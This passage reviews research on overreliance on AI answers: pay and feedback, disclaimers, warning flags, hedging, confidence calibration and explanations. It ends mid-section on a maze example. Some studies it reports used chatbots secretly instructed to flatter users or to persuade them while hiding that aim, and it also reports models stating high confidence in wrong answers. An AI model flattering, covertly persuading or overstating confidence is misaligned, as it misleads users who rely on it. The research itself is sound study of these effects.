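If people follow wrong answers because they don't bother to think, pay and feedback should make them do it less often. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each question they got right, and told them immediately whether each of their answers was right. Among participants who opened the chat, those with pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for those who got neither. They also accepted slightly more of the AI's right answers (92.2%, against 87.6%).

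The participants with pay and feedback became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just warier of all advice. Discrimination, the signal-detection measure of this ability, improved from about 0.3 to about 1.2. These participants still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

The experiment can't separate the effects of pay and feedback because every participant got both or neither. Pay may have made people work harder. Those who copied the chatbot and then saw "incorrect" may also have learned that it could be wrong, much as Bahner's students learned from faults in training. Feedback also shows people that the obvious answer to this kind of puzzle is wrong, which would help them even without AI. Participants with pay and feedback did better on a puzzle they had to solve alone (64%, against 42%). To tell the effects apart, the experiment would have needed one group with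 only pay and another with only feedback.

Marcoccia and colleagues tested pay without feedback in three experiments. Participants in the paid groups earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The results for people with AI were:

| AI advice | Correct, unpaid | Correct, paid | "I don't know", unpaid | "I don't know", paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
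| On request | 10% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| On request, with reminders about pay | 11% | 16% | 2% | 8% |
| Shown automatically, with reminders about pay | 7% | 14% | 1% | 7% |

On average, paying participants raised their accuracy from about 9% to 16%, well below the 27% to 33% that people achieved without AI. When people could choose whether to see the advice, paid participants asked for it less often, for example on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

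The puzzle and film tasks differ too much for us to conclude that feedback produced most of the effect Shaw and Nave found. Effort can help people solve a puzzle about a bat and a ball, but it won't help someone who has never seen *Momo* name the color of the turtle. In two of the three film experiments, pay did not improve accuracy among people without AI either.

Neither remedy transfers easily to ordinary chatbot use. The lawyer Aarons had far more at stake than 20 cents a question, yet still filed the brief with invented witnesses. Immediate feedback requires somebody to know the right answer already, so it suits training exercises better than real work.

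### When deferring is rational

Guo and colleagues point out that someone who can't tell when a usually reliable AI is wrong may do best to follow it every time. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be optimal when the system is better than the person.

In the first experiment, participants with access to the AI got about 51% of the puzzles right, averaged over its right and wrong answers, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. The AI helped on balance even though it was wrong about half the time. If each right answer had helped as much and each wrong answer had hurt as much as they did in the experiment, the AI would have helped on balance as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles.

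The case for deferring to AI is stronger in medicine. In another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they would have done better on those cases by deferring more. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

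Relying on an AI is sensible if people can reasonably expect it to be right, so Marcoccia and colleagues are wrong to conclude that their results can't reflect sensible delegation just because the AI was almost always wrong. Participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail, and anyone used to getting good answers from chatbots had some reason to expect another. With equal gains and losses, answering is worthwhile if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and many participants may honestly have thought that it was. Their mistake doesn't show that the decision was unreasonable, even though it lost them money. In the experiment with reminders and advice on request, paid participants with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with half a cent for those without it.

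The trial with planted errors also can't show whether relying less on AI would have improved the physicians' overall scores, because no group worked without it. Some of their mistakes were probably avoidable, though, since they had case details and other resources they could have used to catch the planted errors.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closest to an answer. It included both right and wrong advice, and each puzzle contained everything needed to check a proposed solution. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball can't cost 10 cents, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Participants who received neither feedback nor a bonus for correct answers accepted right and wrong advice at nearly the same rate, while those who received both told them apart much better. The first group could therefore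 have caught more errors than it did, though it may have been reasonable not to try, since they earned nothing extra for being right.

To test that, an experimenter would have to tell participants how often the AI is right, or let them learn it, and pay them a known amount for accuracy. The experimenter could then compare the participants' earnings with what a rational person with the same information would earn, as Guo and colleagues propose, and subtract a reasonable amount for the effort of checking.

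## Do general disclaimers change what people do?

In most trials so far, a general disclaimer has made little or no measurable difference to how people use an AI's answers. Organizations like disclaimers because they can use one line of text for every answer. Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that general warnings are among the easiest remedies to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects. But only three of the 18 studies in their table tested a general warning, so the details of each trial matter a good deal.

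### Medical students and ambiguous cases

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own disclaimer on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases and chose between two possible diagnoses for each. After each choice, the student saw a message, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could switch. One group also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

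The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. At the baseline switching rate of 15.3%, that interval corresponds to rates from roughly 8% to 32%. These data are compatible with a notice that halved the rate of switching or doubled it, so "fail" in the title is too strong.

The choice of cases also limits the result. Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so no advice was plainly wrong, and switching diagnoses couldn't be classed as overreliance or as a sensible correction. The experiment therefore measured how readily students took advice, not how well they rejected bad advice. The students also took little advice to begin with. Their weight of advice was 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in earlier advice-taking experiments, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that it could hardly fall further. Shaw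 and Nave's participants followed most of the wrong answers they consulted, so a warning could have reduced their reliance by far more.

In two experiments by Peters and Scharlau (2025), participants sorted geometric shapes into categories or judged whether images were real or AI-generated, while the researchers deliberately lowered the quality of the AI's advice. Some participants were told to question every piece of advice. According to TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the researchers' own center, this instruction hardly affected how people used the advice and tended to worsen their performance. But participants' trust did fall as the advice got worse, and it did not fully recover when the advice improved. Students in the spacecraft simulations had also learned more from an aid's failures than from being told it could fail.

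### Banners over a flattering chatbot

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest trial of warning labels, and its 2,610 participants were enough to detect fairly small effects. They each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". In an earlier experiment, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), this kind of flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict.

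One group saw no banner. The others saw one of three throughout the chat. The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The flattery banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The harm banner added that this has been shown to damage people's relationships and well-being. The table gives the effect of each banner in standard deviations (Cohen's d), with 95% confidence intervals for the last two outcomes:

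| Outcome | Basic banner | Flattery banner | Harm banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

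The two explicit banners slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. No banner significantly changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues see a gap between what people think of an AI and how much it influences them.

The evidence for that gap is stronger for making amends than for feeling in the right. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect that mattered. The harm banner's interval for making amends stops at 0.09, which rules out a benefit of 0.15. For feeling in the right, the intervals for the two explicit banners allow for a benefit of 0.19 or 0.20. The estimates, −0.08 and −0.09, are also close to the statistically significant −0.11 drop in perceived objectivity, so the gap on this outcome may only reflect similar effects falling just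 on either side of the significance threshold.

Both outcomes also came from a questionnaire at the end of the chat, and nobody checked whether participants later apologized. A private quarrel has no established correct answer, so being swayed by the chatbot is not overreliance in the narrow sense.

### A warning, a disclaimer and a correction

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) studied a misleading text instead of a conversation. They used ChatGPT to produce a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. Their first experiment split 603 American adults into six groups, and most participants read this article. All participants then rated their agreement with seven statements on the subject. Those who had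 read the article agreed more than those who had instead read about a retired radio host.

ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, shown after the article, did not significantly reduce that agreement (p = 0.64). In a Bayesian analysis, the data were nearly six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one. But with only about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

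Before reading the article, another group read a 174-word warning that AI systems can reproduce human biases and make false claims. The warning lowered their general trust in AI-generated information, but they agreed with the article's position about as much as people who had read no warning.

The second experiment, with 620 new participants, used an article containing invented experts and statistics. A longer advance warning again lowered trust, and this time it may have weakened the article's influence a little (d = 0.25, p = 0.07). A 77-word correction after the article did weaken its influence (d = 0.36, p = 0.008). The correction told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and briefly gave the main criticisms of the theory. People who got both the warning and the correction did not differ significantly from those who had never seen the misleading arguments.

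The groups that got only a warning or only a correction did not differ significantly, so we can't conclude that corrections work and warnings don't. Spearing and colleagues also never compared the short disclaimer with the correction in the same experiment. The result for the warning and correction together is more informative. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who had learned to distrust AI still didn't know enough economics to find the flaws, and that the correction gave them the knowledge they lacked. But a correction requires somebody to know that the text is wrong, and a company that knew a chatbot's answer was wrong could fix the answer instead.

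### A tutor that added a caution to every reply

The most encouraging result comes from *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 199 students in a Canadian university course on databases. The students did an assignment for bonus credit toward their grade. They answered a question alone and could then revise their answer with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, the researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply with a caution about its limitations, such as a reminder to verify the information for their specific problem.

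The tutor handled this question badly, and on average students lost marks by consulting it:

| Measure | With cautions | Without cautions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Number of changes to the answer | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.19 |
| Words per message to the tutor | 26 | 22 | 0.03 |

The scores differ by 0.09 marks. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.18, so the disclaimers may have done nothing or may have prevented the whole loss. The data support Bo, Kumar and colleagues' statement that disclaimers "may effectively mitigate" overreliance, but not their statement elsewhere that disclaimers improved performance.

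These cautions might work better than a line under a text box because they appeared inside the reply, where students were already reading, and the tutor could word them to fit the conversation. The students' longer messages suggest that they thought more about their questions, or at least explained them more fully.

But the command to add cautions was in the tutor's hidden instructions, so it may also have changed the tutor's advice. The tutor was also often wrong on this question, so general wariness alone would have saved students some marks. Bo, Wan and Anderson compared a disclaimer with two other remedies. Blanchard and colleagues report that all three reduced overreliance in some settings but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, so this disclaimer too may have only made people warier in general.

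### Lessons instead of notices

A single sentence can't explain much, so some researchers have tried short lessons. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, worked with 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. Nineteen read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. It took them about four minutes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All of them then worked on eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's answers in front of them, half of which were wrong:

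| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong advice followed | 55.9% | 48.7% |

The drop in how often students followed wrong advice could easily be due to chance. The drop in how often they followed right advice is larger and statistically significant (p = 0.025). These averages imply that discrimination, on the signal-detection measure, fell from about 0.7 to about 0.4, so if anything the lesson made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. That estimate is very rough because there were so few students.

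Other lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel that reduced both overreliance and underreliance. They also cite Chiang and Yin, who reduced overreliance by telling people in a short text that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy program improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

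Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, tested a brief animation and a set of images about health questions with Australian adults who had no university education. Both made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT the riskier questions but didn't change their intentions to ask lower-risk ones. A disclaimer should produce this selective caution, but the result is about what people plan to ask, not whether they would catch a wrong answer.

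### Why the effects are weak

A general disclaimer doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so a user who takes it seriously can only check everything or trust everything a little less. Chiang and Yin's text was more useful because it described when to be suspicious. Blanchard and colleagues cite similar work by Cabrera and colleagues, who found that describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people in three domains catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately.

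Most users also already know that chatbots make mistakes. The students in Puppart and Aru's study did not report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations from the full lesson than from the introduction, possibly because they knew about these limitations beforehand.

An experiment on political persuasion shows how much it matters whether a notice tells people something new. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that was instructed to argue for a policy and hide its aim of persuading them. The chatbot moved people's attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI. In the labeled group, 97.8% remembered the label, so they had not overlooked it. But at least 98% of people in every group, including the one with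 no notice, knew they had talked to an AI.

A third group saw the same label with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their attitudes shifted by only 6.3 points. So a notice can change how people respond if it tells them something they didn't know. But the experiment does not show that this notice helped people separate good arguments from bad ones. Its estimated effect was to reduce the shift on all 60 policy issues, and good arguments presumably became less persuasive along with bad ones.

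Even a notice that changes someone's opinion of a system may not change what they do with its answer. Spearing and colleagues' advance warning lowered trust in AI far more clearly than it reduced the article's influence, and the explicit banners over the flattering chatbot showed a similar pattern, at least for making amends. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's considered judgment of the chatbot, while flattery influences them by making them feel understood. None of their banners reduced that feeling. With factual questions, the reason may simply be that people who distrust ChatGPT but have no better answer will often use the one on the screen, just as the bank client may follow an adviser they distrust.

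A disclaimer can even improve someone's opinion of the AI. In Todkar's survey of 52 people (*The Transparency Trap*, 2026), one respondent felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. One person's answer shows only that this reaction is possible.

Users may also think that a warning is meant for other people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues point to the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. None of these disclaimer trials tested this explanation directly. An experimenter could do so by asking people how likely they and others are to be misled, and checking whether a notice changes only their estimate for others. Relatedly, some students in the database course wanted somebody else to be responsible for checking. One asked for a guarantee that any mistakes in the tutor's information would count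 against the tutor "and not on me".

### Habituation

People usually respond less to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. The best evidence comes from computer security. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to security warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions the apps requested. The decline was smaller when the appearance of the warnings kept changing.

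Hospitals have a similar problem with drug safety alerts. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Those figures alone don't prove habituation, because many alerts were irrelevant to the patient and clinicians were right to override them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found more direct evidence among primary care clinicians, who became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats.

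A chatbot's disclaimer seems at least as likely to lose its effect over time as a security warning or a drug alert. Those warnings usually interrupt the user and require a click, whereas the line under a text box requires nothing and looks the same on every visit. It also appears with many answers that turn out to be fine, so ignoring it is nearly always harmless.

No trial of an AI disclaimer appears to have followed the same users for weeks, though longer studies are feasible. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) tracked people who discussed misinformation with a chatbot over four weeks and found that their accuracy without its help declined, but it studied the effects of the conversations rather than of warnings.

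Without such a trial, it is hard to say how much habituation contributes to the weak results. Participants in Spearing and colleagues' experiment saw the notice once in a short session, so they can't have become habituated to it there. Habituation could still explain the result if they had already learned to ignore the same sentence on ChatGPT's own page. The tutor's cautions and the disclosure of a chatbot's instructions were new to people, and both research teams warn that the effect may weaken with time. The benefits they measured on first exposure are therefore probably larger than a regular user would get.

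## Do warnings work better when tied to a particular answer?

Warnings can work better when tied to a particular answer, because a warning that appears on only some answers can show users which ones to check. It must appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Otherwise, a marked answer is no more likely to be wrong than an unmarked one, and the warning is no more informative than a general disclaimer.

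Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. One version shows a notice with every answer. Another version flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones:

| | Notice on every answer | Flag on some answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers marked | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Right answers marked | 900 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Marked answers that are wrong | 10% | 44% |
| Unmarked answers that are wrong | (none unmarked) | 3.6% |
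| Errors found by checking 160 marked answers | about 16 | 70 |

More than half of the answers marked by this flag are still right. If every question had two options and the user switched to the other option whenever the flag appeared, they would correct 70 wrong answers and change 90 right answers to wrong ones. The flag is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but not enough reason to reject it.

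### Well-aimed and badly aimed warnings

The same warning can help or harm depending on where it appears. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people judge recorded moves by an AI that picked puzzle pieces from a partner's description, such as "the pink spiral piece". People who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. For another group, the researchers added an exact description of the chosen piece, and they also added an expression of doubt when they knew the move was wrong. That group accepted 36% of wrong moves but still accepted 74% of right ones.

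A system in real use can't identify which of its moves are wrong. The researchers also tested doubts based on the model's uncertainty, which barely distinguished right moves from wrong ones. People deferred to these doubts but made no better decisions.

Highlighting in AI search results has also helped when it marked numbers that were likely to be wrong. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Participants used a search tool based on GPT-3, an early language model. For some, the tool showed a measurement in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less. Others also saw the more probable numbers in green. On a task where the tool tended to err, 26% of people without highlighting chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only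 red and 58% of those who saw both colors. Accuracy on two easier tasks was about the same in all three groups.

Highlighting worked mainly by making people ask again. Among those who saw it and began with a single question comparing the two cars, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up on an easy task, compared with 15 of 31 on the hard one. Asking again usually produced the right figures because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first in the hard task. Without that help, a chatbot that has confused two measurements may well repeat the mistake.

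In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people GPT-4o mini's answers to eight hard medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the less probable words. The study did not arrange for these signals to be accurate. Accuracy was 66% without the signals and 62% to 65% with them, and the differences were not significant.

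Some of the signals made people less careful. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. When each reasoning step had a score, people clicked a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, perhaps because they felt the steps had already been checked. How the signals were targeted may not fully explain why these results differ from the car experiment's, since these questions were also hard to check. One participant who reported verifying everything carefully got only half of them right.

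A word's probability is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true, because it can be low when several synonyms would fit. In a programming experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by Spatharioti and colleagues, highlighting code that people were likely to edit worked better than highlighting code with low probability.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can also express doubt in words, and the wording strongly affects whether people rely on the answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people in a simulated trivia task relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those with "I'm sure it's".

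Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested expressions of doubt on 404 people answering eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resources they liked, and most also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

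| | No AI | AI, no doubt | AI, impersonal doubt | AI, first-person doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Correct, all questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it significantly less and were significantly more accurate than when it expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that were not significant. The two kinds of doubt did not differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment is weak evidence that first-person wording works better than impersonal wording.

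Kim and colleagues assigned the doubts at random, so an answer with a doubt was no more likely to be wrong than one without. The doubts therefore couldn't show people which answers were wrong, and probably helped by prompting them to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others. Even a random prompt to check can be useful, but only where people can find the right answer themselves.

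Doubt also led some people to reject right answers. Within the impersonal group, accuracy on questions the AI got right was 94.8% when it expressed no doubt and 83.1% when it did. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 48.0%. If those effects held elsewhere, impersonal doubt expressed at random would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about nine percentage points. For first-person doubt, the loss on right answers was only three or four percentage points, and the break-even AI accuracy was around 70%. These estimates are rough, and the comparison between whole groups in the table shows no loss on right answers.

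### Recognizing a doubtful answer and correcting it

Without such cues, people are bad at telling which answers to doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. For GPT-3.5, the estimates differed from the model's actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because people overestimated it.

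The researchers also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models' confidence, calculated from their internal probabilities, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

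In a second experiment, the explanations opened with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence, regardless of the model's internal confidence. To simulate a chatbot whose wording followed its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates from cases where the two matched. For all three models tested, these estimates were closer to the model's accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But they generally remained less accurate than the models' own confidence.

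Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Kim's participants could search the web, which may be why doubt raised their accuracy.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, found a similar problem with warnings about types of cases. They divided 225 people among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labeling satellite images and identifying birds. Participants worked without AI, with AI, or with AI and notes on its weak points, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The notes appeared on 7 of the AI's 8 wrong answers and only 3 of its 22 right ones, so they singled out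 errors even more accurately than the flag in the calculation.

Yet people with the notes were not significantly more accurate overall than people with the AI alone in any of the three tasks. The notes clearly helped with only one of the six types of case they covered, telling apart two similar woodpeckers. Each group had about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects, but the result is weaker than the summary by Blanchard and colleagues suggests.

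The fake reviews are the most puzzling case. The notes made no significant difference on reviews with many exclamation marks, where the AI was right only 20% of the time. Because there were just two possible answers, anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time. Even a precise warning may therefore need to tell people what to do.

### How well current models' confidence matches their accuracy

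A chatbot that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. But its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check, so it amounts to a general disclaimer. The model must report less confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones for the warning to be useful.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier measurements of how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and reports an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The average in one large comparison was 0.79. If confidence scores follow the normal curves of signal detection theory, then at an AUROC of 0.79, warnings that flag 10% of right answers would catch only about 44% of wrong ones. Catching 70% of wrong answers would mean flagging about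 27% of right ones.

Models that reason at length before answering have tended to state their confidence more accurately. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models from 2025 and 0.48 for the other models. But newer models are not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, while the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst calibration in the study.

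Newer models differ greatly from task to task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for all 123 of its answers in one version of a question-answering test. Its average confidence was 98.5%, and 17% of the answers were wrong. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), where models had to name the author of a text, Google's Gemini 4 models were also overconfident on average but gave much lower confidence to most of their wrong answers. The published figures are enough to work out what a flag based on low confidence would have marked:

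| Model and task | Answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, questions with buried evidence | Confidence below 90% | 15% | 1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, naming authors | Confidence below 25% | 84% | 9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, naming authors | Confidence below 25% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, naming authors | Confidence below 25% | 91% | 23% |

Confidence scores may be unusually reliable when models name authors, because a model either recognizes a writer's style or has little to go on. Even so, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time. Anthropic's Claude models were underconfident instead. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers.

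In all these tests, the researchers asked for a number. Chatbot users usually see only the doubts that a model includes in its reply, which can be much less informative. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If those rates held for the chatbot with 100 wrong answers in 1,000, 20% of its hedged answers would be wrong. So would 8.6% of its unhedged answers, which is only slightly below the 10% error rate for all its answers.

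### Unmarked answers and false alarms

Users may still read an unmarked answer as safe. One of Kim's participants wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." Shading the improbable words may have raised agreement for the same reason, by making the rest of the answer look sound. The harm depends on how many errors the flag misses. Users can reasonably relax somewhat if flagging lowers the error rate among unmarked answers from 10% to 3.6%, but not if it lowers it only to 8.6%. If a chatbot had flagged a few phrases in Aarons's trial summary but not the invented police officers, he might have been more likely to believe the officers were real.

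False alarms become a larger problem as AI improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same flag would mark 7 wrong answers and 99 right ones, and users might learn to ignore it. A designer could reserve the flag for the most doubtful answers, but it would then miss more errors. Kim's participants saw eight answers each and Spatharioti's completed three tasks, too few to test whether users learn to ignore a flag.

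## Do explanations and sources help people catch errors?

Explanations and sources can help people catch an AI's errors when checking the explanation or source takes much less effort than working out the answer. Otherwise, explanations often just make people accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. Designers had hoped explanations would help more, because users who can see the reasons for an answer might notice that they are bad, whereas a flag only marks the answer as doubtful.

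*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists early experiments in which people did better with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. In every one, the AI alone would have done better still. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, for instance, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. These gains don't show that explanations helped people catch the AI's errors, because an explanation that only made people more trusting would also have raised their accuracy.

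### Explanations from an AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of them, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with 50 beer reviews in one task and 50 book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), each with four options.

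One group in each task worked alone. The others saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and most of these also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote arguments of one or two sentences, including for the wrong answers. Some versions also explained the AI's second choice, either always or only when its confidence was low.

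On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 84% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence score, people were right 89% of the time. When they also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the recommendation and confidence score alone in any of the tasks.

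These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its answers either way. On book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, and participants found out after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught them to rely on the AI less.

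Everyone with AI help saw a confidence score for each answer, so the experiment measured the effect of adding explanations to that score, not the effect of explanations alone. When asked how they had used the AI, only about 2% of the LSAT participants described using its explanations to check its answers, which suggests that few people used them this way.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reply that people may skip such checks because they aren't worth the effort. On their cost-benefit account, people check an answer when they expect the gain to outweigh the effort. They argue that judging an argument about an LSAT question takes about as much thought as answering the question, and that a short review is so easy to judge that an explanation saves hardly any work.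 They say explanations also saved little work in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where the AI explained its estimates for photographed meals by listing ingredients.

Suppose a participant earns 50 cents for finding the right exit from a maze, and an AI suggests the right exit 80% of the time. Solving the maze takes a minute, and the participant values a minute of effort at 20 cents. The AI also gives its route. If it draws the route on the maze, checking takes six seconds. If it lists the steps in words ("left, up, right..."), checking takes a full minute. Assume that a wrong exit always comes with an impossible route, and that a participant who finds one then solves the maze alone:

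| What the participant does | Chance of being right | Average cost of effort | Average gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the suggestion | 80% | 0 cents | 40 cents |
| Ignores the AI and solves the maze | 100% | 20 cents | 30 cents |
| Checks the drawn route | 100% | 6 cents | 44 cents |
| Checks the written route | 100% | 24 cents | 26 cents |

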